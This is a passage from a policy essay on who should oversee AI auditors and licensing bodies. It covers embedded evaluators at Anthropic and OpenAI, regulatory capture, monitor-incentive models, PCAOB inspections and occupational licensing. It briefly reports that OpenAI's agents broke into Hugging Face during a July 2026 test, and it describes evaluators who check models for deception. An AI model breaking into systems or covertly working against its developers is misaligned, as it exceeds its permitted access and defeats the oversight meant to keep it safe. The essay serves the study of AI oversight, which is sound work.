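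A clearinghouse would reduce V more than any of the AI laws passed in 2026. A developer could not replace an auditor it disliked with a friendlier one, and the auditor's next assignment would come from the clearinghouse. The plan's four main recommendations do not include back-checks. An assigned auditor would still save c by doing a perfunctory job, so the clearinghouse would also need to repeat some audits.

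Some developers will likely object to the cost of audits, but it seems affordable. A $2.5 million audit would take 0.5% of annual revenue from a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and a far smaller share from the largest developers. Making the fee voluntary is a greater problem, because developers who expected a bad report could stay out. Members could also leave in protest. If six companies shared the cost equally and one left, the clearinghouse would lose a sixth of its income, so it would have a financial reason to avoid displeasing them. A compulsory fee, or a law that made some benefit depend on joining, would deal with both problems.

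Qualified auditors are scarcer than the money to pay them. Random assignment would make it hard for a developer to court any one auditor if the clearinghouse had 20 capable ones to choose from, but with only four, the developer would soon know them all, and some would have conflicts of interest. Auditors' staff might also hope to work for the developer one day, and random assignment wouldn't prevent that. The clearinghouse could start with less specialised systems, which more firms are qualified to audit, and use part of the fees to train people for the harder work.

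Developers will also object that an auditor they didn't choose could leak their secrets. This fear has some basis, since attackers target even careful evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A clearinghouse could require auditors to work on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law allows. It could also let developers reject an auditor for a documented security problem or conflict of interest. The clearinghouse should rule on these objections itself, because a developer with an unrestricted veto could in effect choose its own auditor.

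### METR's staff at Anthropic

While Congress considers such ideas, two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks.

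*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-person METR team uses company equipment and has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

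METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

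Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions lower q, because outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether METR drew the right conclusion from it. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusion and say publicly whether it agreed.

METR has shown that it will contradict a company it reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

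METR is also unusual because it takes no money from AI companies, though it does use a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies whose models it tests. It lives on donations, which it cannot accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but METR could not do this work without Anthropic's permission.

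*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced the terms, argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, it was too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The essay quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

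The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident examiners, who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because they work for a public agency with legal powers. The complaint about social ties is also fair, but it would apply to most people who understand these models. METR's published disagreement suggests these ties do not always prevent frank criticism, though one mild disagreement is limited evidence.

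### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also concluded that the pilot did not meet the pledge, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

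METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

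Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is a good sign of its independence, but an offer of that size is a larger V than any audit fee.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree.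 Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, with the further restriction that they may publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

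| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic grants access close to that of its own risk teams | Four agreed questions, with limited access | Agreed review of selected tests; OpenAI rules on further requests |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within predefined categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for non-public information |
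| How access can end | Anthropic can revoke it, according to Gyges | After four months, unless OpenAI agrees to more | After six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

Transluce is also barred from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which excludes some of the most important findings. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish it.

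Because OpenAI has invited several assessors, it could ask two of them to examine the same model separately and publish how far they agreed. Anthropic's arrangement with METR alone does not offer that option. The comparison would be a rough back-check and would help answer Cotra's question about whether the methods are reliable enough for one auditor to check another.

The company can dismiss any of the assessors. A short pilot adds to its influence, because an assessor who hopes for a longer visit in 2027 has a reason to be agreeable in 2026. A fixed term of two or three years, with an outside body deciding on renewal, would remove much of that influence. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. METR has shown that an evaluator can raise money elsewhere, so governments would help more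 by taking over the power to appoint and dismiss evaluators than by funding them.

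## Who oversees the licensing body

A government that appointed and dismissed AI auditors would have great power over them, and somebody would have to check how it used that power. Licensing bodies can be careless or underfunded. They can also come to serve the people or firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that capture was the normal result, because an industry cares far more about its regulator's decisions than most of the public does. He thought occupations often seek licensing to keep competitors out.

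### Guards in a line and guards in a circle

The Roman poet Juvenal joked that a husband who hired guards to watch his wife would need somebody to watch the guards. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) treats this as a problem in economics. Leonid Hurwicz wrote the lecture after sharing the Nobel prize for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. He considered enforcement successful when breaking a rule is less attractive than following it. If the enforcers are self-interested too, each of them needs another enforcer, and so on without end.

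Hurwicz thought things were "not so bad" in practice. Some people, whom he called intervenors, are honest for ethical reasons and have enough power or status to discourage bad behaviour below them. Voters can also act as the top guardians, because they suffer from bad enforcement and can dismiss the officials responsible. Even ambition can help, as in his example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. The sting protected those senior officials from blame and advanced their careers.

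He also suggested arranging the guards in a circle instead of a line, so that each watches another. With three guards, one would also look after the treasure. Peer review among accreditation bodies works a little like this, and in both cases the participants could agree to leave one another alone.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, examined how such deals affect a line of checkers who care only about money. Suppose a checker discovers that the previous one lied. Exposing the lie would earn the checker $60,000 and cost the liar a $100,000 fine, so both are better off if the liar pays the checker $80,000 to stay silent. To prevent this, the reward must be at least as large as the fine. But a large reward tempts the checker to make accusations without investigating. Only a still larger fine, imposed after the next checker finds out, would deter that. The next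 checker would then need a larger reward too.

Rewards therefore have to grow without limit. If they cannot, and investigations sometimes miss a lie, nobody in the line investigates honestly. A short line also fails, because the last checker has nobody to fear and no reason to do the work. The checker before can then cheat safely, and the same is true of each earlier checker, back to the first.

Strulovici concluded that institutions need some people who behave ethically. That seems right, and if so, who runs a licensing body matters more than how many committees sit above them. It is also a reason to keep neighbouring checkers from settling their differences in private.

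### Ann's secret withdrawals

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to keep a self-interested monitor honest when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see the result. Rahman's 2010 version illustrates the problem with a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Bob has no reason to count if she pays him a flat wage, and he can invent a mismatch if she pays him a bonus for finding one.

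Ann's solution is to take money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none.

Suppose counting costs Bob $5 worth of effort, and Ann takes money on one night in five. Without counting, Bob does best by always reporting no mismatch, which is right 80% of the time. If his wage is w, counting pays when

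w − $5 ≥ 0.8 × w, so w ≥ $25

If Ann took money on only one night in 20, the wage would have to be $100. She can save most of this by paying more for the rarer answer. Bob would get $100 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $5.26 for correctly reporting none. He would then average $5 a night by guessing, whichever answer he gave. Counting would earn him an average of $10, or $5 after subtracting $5 for his effort, so a few extra cents would make it the better choice.

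The method needs several assumptions:

- Bob must not learn when Ann has taken money. Rahman acknowledges that the arrangement fails if the people involved share their secret instructions.
- Ann must be able to pay the prize. If she took money on one night in 1,000, the prize for catching her would have to be $5,000.
- Real thefts must be rare. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob loses his pay by reporting the truth. At a flat wage, he would do better to keep quiet if such nights were more common than Ann's.
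- Ann must keep her word, because she could save money by lying about what she took.

Because of the last assumption, the method still requires somebody trustworthy at the top. Ann owns the restaurant and wants an accurate count. A licensing body has no such owner, although an audit office that works for the legislature comes fairly close.

Such an office can test a public agency as well as its staff. Rahman describes covert operations by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Its investigators smuggled nuclear materials across the American border, obtained Medicare billing numbers without the proper documents, and made labour complaints to see how the Labor Department handled them. Investigators could test an AI licensing body by applying as a fictitious audit firm with worthless qualifications. Like the planted test cases for reviewers, this would show whether the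 body applied its standards, but not whether the standards were good.

### When another layer helps

Suppose that an AI system's reviewer, its auditor and the licensing body each catch 70% of the faults that reach them, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The share of faults that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

If the licensing body just reads the auditor's report, it will find only what the auditor found. Then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, gets through, the same as with two layers.

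Most real arrangements are somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of faults are of a kind that nobody in the field knows how to detect, and each layer still catches 70% of all faults. Three layers would let about 6.7% through, and no number of layers could reduce that below 5%. People may also work less carefully when they know others will check after them. If this lowered each layer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, three layers would let 12.5% through, which is more than two careful layers would.

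Where each layer of oversight gets its evidence matters more than how many layers there are. When the Independent Monitoring Authority looked into the Universal Credit advances model, it got much of its evidence from the department that ran the model. A licensing body that never tests AI systems itself will also have to rely on evidence from those who run them.

### The board that inspects American auditors

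After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline firms that audit public companies. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. The board is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. Only two members may be certified accountants, which helps protect the board from capture by the profession it oversees. Public companies and brokers must pay fees to fund the board, so an audit firm cannot reduce the board's income by complaining.

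The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits based on apparent risk and some at random, then read the auditor's working papers and question the staff. Outsiders most closely watch the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it, though the company's accounts may still be correct.

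Inspectors don't repeat the whole audit, so they may miss things a company has hidden from both them and the auditor. They are good at detecting work the auditor never did.

Inspections seem to have driven out some weak auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The firms that left had worse reviews than those that stayed. Their clients moved to auditors who were more likely to warn that a company might fail, which suggests that the new auditors were stricter. The same law raised auditors' costs in other ways, so inspections may not be the only cause of the exits. A similar loss would do more harm to AI auditing, which has few capable firms.

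The latest results look excellent. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

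The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of them in 2025, compared with 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton.

### Better audits or a gentler inspector

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspector may have changed more than the auditors did. The recent trend would have put the Big Four rate at 14% to 17% for 2025. The post puts the probability of EY's improvement happening by luck at one in 6,000. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors became more lenient, or the inspectors picked different audits.

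The board's circumstances give some grounds for suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, reduced its budget and required it to cut staff. A law firm told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

Firms have 30 days to object to a draft inspection report, and the board may change it before publication. Firms can also ask the SEC to review the final version. The Big Four reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July this time, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. According to the post, the dates may have differed because the board removed some findings after firms objected. This is speculation, since the law keeps both the drafts and the objections confidential.

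Other evidence is mixed. The rate has been low before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives 12% for the Big Four in 2020. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The board also still finds many deficiencies elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports them in 66% of the brokerage audits the board inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, covers an October staff report that found continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

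Regulators in other countries saw the opposite trend, with a slight increase in inspection findings in their 2025 survey, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. American enforcement has also weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 auditing cases finalised before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July and five under the acting chair who followed.

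Both explanations could be partly true. Outsiders could judge much better if the board published how many findings its inspectors drafted and how many were kept. Without those figures, they may have to wait to see whether companies with clean audits later have to correct their accounts.

The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to revamp its inspection programme, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). By August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). Audits are meant to protect investors, so closing that office could give audit firms relatively more influence over the board.

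### The stolen inspection lists

An inspection measures ordinary work only if the auditor doesn't know which audits the inspector will choose. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been poor, hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential plans with him. Over the next two years, other people, including one who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG staff went back over those audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

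KPMG learned of the leak from someone inside the firm in early 2017, dismissed those involved and told the authorities. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by KPMG auditors who had shared answers to internal training exams, including ethics tests.

In Rahman's story, this is Bob learning which nights Ann has taken the money. An AI licensing body would have similar secrets, such as planted faults and test questions, and its staff would get even more tempting job offers from the companies they inspect. The body could keep the lists of faults and questions from most employees and choose some cases at the last minute. Requiring staff to wait before joining a licensed firm would also help.

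### Britain's regulator of regulators

Britain has a separate body to oversee the regulators that license health workers. Parliament created what is now the Professional Standards Authority after an inquiry into the deaths of children who had heart surgery in Bristol. The Authority oversees ten regulators, including the General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), and reports to Parliament. The regulators pay for it through compulsory fees. These fees create less of a conflict of interest than an audit client's would, because the regulators can't switch to another overseer.

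The Authority reviews each regulator against published standards on matters such as guidance, registration and complaint handling. It also reads disciplinary panels' final decisions. If it thinks a decision does too little to protect the public, it can appeal to the courts, which can substitute a different penalty or send the case back. This is a strong check because the Authority looks at the case itself and need not rely on the regulator's description.

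The Authority cannot appeal a penalty for being too harsh, though the professional can. It also generally cannot appeal when a regulator closes a case before a hearing, so appeals would not stop a regulator from dropping too many complaints. The Authority cannot order a regulator to meet its standards, but it can publish a bad review and alert ministers or Parliament.

A periodic review can miss serious problems inside a regulator, as happened with the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC). The Professional Standards Authority's review for 2022–23 found that the NMC met nearly all the standards. In 2023 a whistleblower told The Independent that racism and a toxic culture there were affecting decisions about nurses. In 2024 an independent review led by Nazir Afzal, a former chief prosecutor, confirmed serious problems with bullying and racism. The standards had mostly covered the results of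 the NMC's work, and its staff knew much more about how that work was done.

A similar overseer for AI custodian licensing could review the licensing body's decisions and challenge the worst ones in court. It would also need to see the cases the licensing body dropped, which the British law mostly left out.

### Dentists who stopped their competitors

North Carolina's dental board is a good example of how a licensing body can be captured without bribery. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists, and most of the dentists on the board had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. When people without dental licences began whitening teeth in shopping centres and salons at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, though few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and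 many did.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. If people who work in an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board has this immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The Court said what active supervision requires:

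- The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, as well as the procedure behind it.
- The supervisor must be able to veto or change the decision.
- The supervisor must actually do this work. Having the power to do it is not enough.
- The supervisor must not compete in the same market.

The dissenting judges objected that states had long run licensing boards this way, and that courts would struggle to determine when practitioners controlled a board. The ruling also does not stop a board from making bad decisions that do not affect competition. But the four requirements are useful well beyond dentistry because they exclude a supervisor who simply approves whatever the experts submit.

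An AI licensing body run by licensed auditors might make its examination needlessly hard so that fewer people could compete with them. If AI developers ran it, they might prefer auditors who were cheap and undemanding. Putting both groups on the board would not cancel out these interests, since they might agree on a standard that was expensive to meet but led to audits that found very little.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

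Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They expect it to adapt as quickly as the private sector. The nonprofit could hold bad auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, which could begin before any law passed.

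Their paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out any important deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An overseer could use such a scale to punish auditors who claimed more certainty than their work supported.

The comparison with the PCAOB is weaker on timing. A company's accounts for last year stay the same, so inspectors can examine an audit many months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. An overseer could not fairly judge an old audit unless the developer had kept that version of the model, with its settings and tools, and let inspectors run it. Any law creating an auditor of auditors should probably require developers to do both.

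Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would presumably oversee. They deserve credit for inviting supervision, but established auditors can also benefit from an accreditation system that newcomers find hard to enter.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and colleagues, argues that publishing more auditing standards could do active harm, because companies would face many inconsistent ones and ignore them. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising auditing methods as AI changed. This seems better suited to AI than the engineers' schedule of revising an examination every five to seven years. But such a board could also weaken its rules quickly, so it should publish its reasons for changing them and any objections from its members.

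Governments could instead audit AI developers with their own staff. Developers would not choose or pay their auditors, and no private firm would need a license, so there would be one fewer layer to oversee. Government examiners already inspect banks and nuclear plants. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, so governments can recruit at least some people with the necessary skills.

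Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Public examiners can also be timid. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The most practical arrangement may be to add public staff who recheck a random sample of private audits. This would require far fewer experts than auditing everything, and the second check would be independent of the first.

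### Independence after the Slaughter ruling

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the President dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority saw the power to dismiss officials as part of the President's executive power under the Constitution. An agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues them in federal court. The President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors in a separate case on the same day.

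A federal AI licensing body would write rules and revoke licences, so the President could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Making it a nonprofit would not necessarily prevent this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, is a nonprofit, but the Supreme Court removed its members' job protection in 2010, so the SEC can dismiss them at will. After *Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will too. If a body overseeing AI auditors followed the same model, a President friendly with one AI developer could press the body's overseers to remove officials who supported an auditor the developer disliked.

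A respectable argument for making the licensing body answer to the President is that voters, whom Hurwicz made the top guardians, cannot act as guardians if officials answer to nobody they elect. The Court's majority reasoned along similar lines. But voters choose a President for many reasons, and very few will ever have heard of the body that licenses AI auditors, so they have real control over it only when a failure is large enough to make the news.

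The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to limit a President's influence without restricting dismissals, such as requiring a supermajority vote. If three members of a five-member board came from the President's party, a rule requiring four votes to overturn an inspector's finding would require at least one vote from outside that party. The President could leave the other seats empty, so Congress might also set a minimum number of members for any decision. Both rules could leave the board unable to act. It is unclear how far *Slaughter* applies to officials who serve under an agency head, such as a chief licensing examiner.

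Another option is for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch, to check the licensing body. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot cut it short. Congress can remove the head, however, and under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore inspect an AI licensing body and publish its findings, but it could not revoke anybody's licence. The clearinghouse proposed for AI audits could also be open to pressure from the President, because federal officials would supervise it.

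### Who could review California's agency

*Slaughter* concerns the President and federal officials, so it does not change who controls California's Government Operations Agency. The governor can already appoint and dismiss the agency's head. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies could therefore influence how strictly the agency chose independent verification organisations.

The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The dental case probably does not apply here, because the engineers advise and state officials decide. But if the officials lacked the expertise to question the advice, the engineers would in effect write the criteria for their own assessors. A practical test, based on the Supreme Court's requirements for active supervision, is whether someone with no stake in an AI company has examined the substance of each proposal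 and has ever rejected one.

The California State Auditor would be the obvious reviewer. The office is independent of the governor, audits state agencies when a legislative committee asks, and investigates complaints from state employees. It could compare the working groups' drafts with the final criteria to see what the companies had changed. It could also take a sample of the agency's decisions, including rejected applications, and have outside experts decide each case again without seeing the original result. That check would be much more independent than reading the agency's annual summary. However, the State Auditor would have to hire those experts, and many will have worked for the same few companies.

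### Checks from outside

Unlike most other outsiders, courts can overrule a licensing body, but they are slow and depend on somebody bringing a case. An auditor who loses a licence has a strong reason to sue, while a person harmed by an AI system that a lenient auditor approved may never hear of the audit. Court cases will therefore tend to correct excessive strictness more often than leniency, unless somebody can appeal on the public's behalf, as Britain's Professional Standards Authority can.

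Legislatures can demand documents and question officials under oath. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that Congress could probably obtain the PCAOB's confidential drafts this way, though no court has settled the question. It adds that audit committees, the directors who hire a company's auditor, can ask the audit firm what changed between the draft and the final report. But legislators have many other duties, and a department can take months to answer even a persistent committee, as the Public Accounts Committee found when it asked about Universal Credit.

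Journalists and whistleblowers have often found what official checkers missed. A whistleblower revealed the nursing regulator's problems after a favorable official review, and KPMG learned about the stolen lists from one of its own people. Journalists showed how rarely Texas hospitals reported dangerous doctors. These checks are valuable because they use different evidence from the official ones, but nobody can rely on them to cover everything. A whistleblower has to know that something is wrong and be willing to risk a career. A law can reduce that risk by protecting people whether they report to their own managers or to the legislature's auditor.

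Published results make all these checks easier. By law, the PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of a public company's auditor, and outsiders could not have questioned the sudden improvement without those reports. California's independent verification organisations, however, will not have to disclose how many systems failed their assessments.

Counts of passes and failures would not be enough to judge an auditor in a field this small. If an auditor examined four AI systems in a year and passed them all, its true rate of failing systems could still be as high as about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Outsiders would need to read the audit reports, with trade secrets removed, to tell whether the auditor had looked hard enough to find problems.

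## How a custodial licence could be built

Licensing custodians matters less to people who can read a good audit report, because they can judge the auditor's work for themselves. Most people affected by an AI system will never read one. A legislature that wants to protect them must first decide whether to register, certify or license custodians. Only licensing keeps unqualified people from doing the job. In other occupations, it has sometimes saved lives but often raised prices.

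### Midwives and dentists

In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home, with one doctor or one midwife in charge, and many midwives had no training. States began to license midwives at different times, and Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used those differences to estimate the laws' effect between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7% to 8%, or about 45 to 52 deaths per 100,000 live births at the period's average rate of 648. Doctors attended many of those births, so the effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

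Hygiene was improving everywhere at the time, which could have produced a similar pattern, so the researchers checked whether the laws also seemed to reduce deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth. The results suggested that better hygiene was not the explanation. The benefit was greater in states that required midwives to have graduated from a recognised school, and in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly.

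The evidence on dentists is less encouraging. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, examined the teeth of new Air Force personnel who had grown up in different states. A state counted as strict if fewer than 80% of candidates passed its examination and it restricted entry by dentists licensed elsewhere, according to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), which summarises an earlier version of the paper. Recruits from strict states did not have healthier teeth than the others. Moving from the loosest rules to the strictest raised prices by 14% to 16%, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more.

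These findings are compatible, because the dental study compared hard licences with easier ones, while the midwifery study compared a licence with no regulation. A basic first requirement may remove the most dangerous practitioners, and stricter ones added later may mostly limit competition. AI custodians today are closer to the midwives of 1900, which favours starting with a modest examination. But midwives could learn a few simple rules that were known to save lives, such as cleaning their hands and calling a doctor when a birth went wrong, and nobody has a similar set of rules for looking after an AI system.

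A licence is also less useful when customers have better information. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire workers for home improvements. Customers responded more to a worker's reviews than to a verified licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with higher customer satisfaction. Homeowners can inspect a newly painted wall and leave a review, but a patient who arrives by ambulance can't choose who watches the hospital's AI and will rarely know whether that person did a good job.

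### Fewer workers at higher pay

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Opticians, for example, need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. Licensing raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. After counting the value that customers placed on better service, the paper estimated a net loss of 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the supply of labour by 17% to 27%.

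These losses might be smaller for custodians. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* found that a 10% increase in licensing restrictions raised hourly wages by 3.3% and reduced employment by 4.4%, but mainly in low-wage jobs. Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in the number of professional midwives, though they had no figures for the untrained women the laws presumably displaced.

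The 12% loss also leaves out harm to third parties. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of a passer-by hurt at a construction site, who had no say in hiring the builders. Similarly, a hospital hires the custodian, but the patient suffers if the custodian is careless. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether custodians should need a licence, though it is a good guide to how one might affect pay and staffing.

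### The argument for accreditation

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues preferred accreditation to licensing for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight*. By accreditation they meant recognition by a professional organisation instead of the state. They gave three reasons:

- Demand for AI audits was likely to grow quickly, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of workers.
- Government agencies lacked the staff, expertise and speed to inspect AI systems themselves.
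- Accreditation can coexist with public oversight, as it does for financial auditors.

They also found little evidence that tougher licences improve the work. Several studies of accountants found no meaningful effect on quality, and studies of teachers had mixed results. The evidence for training was much better. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

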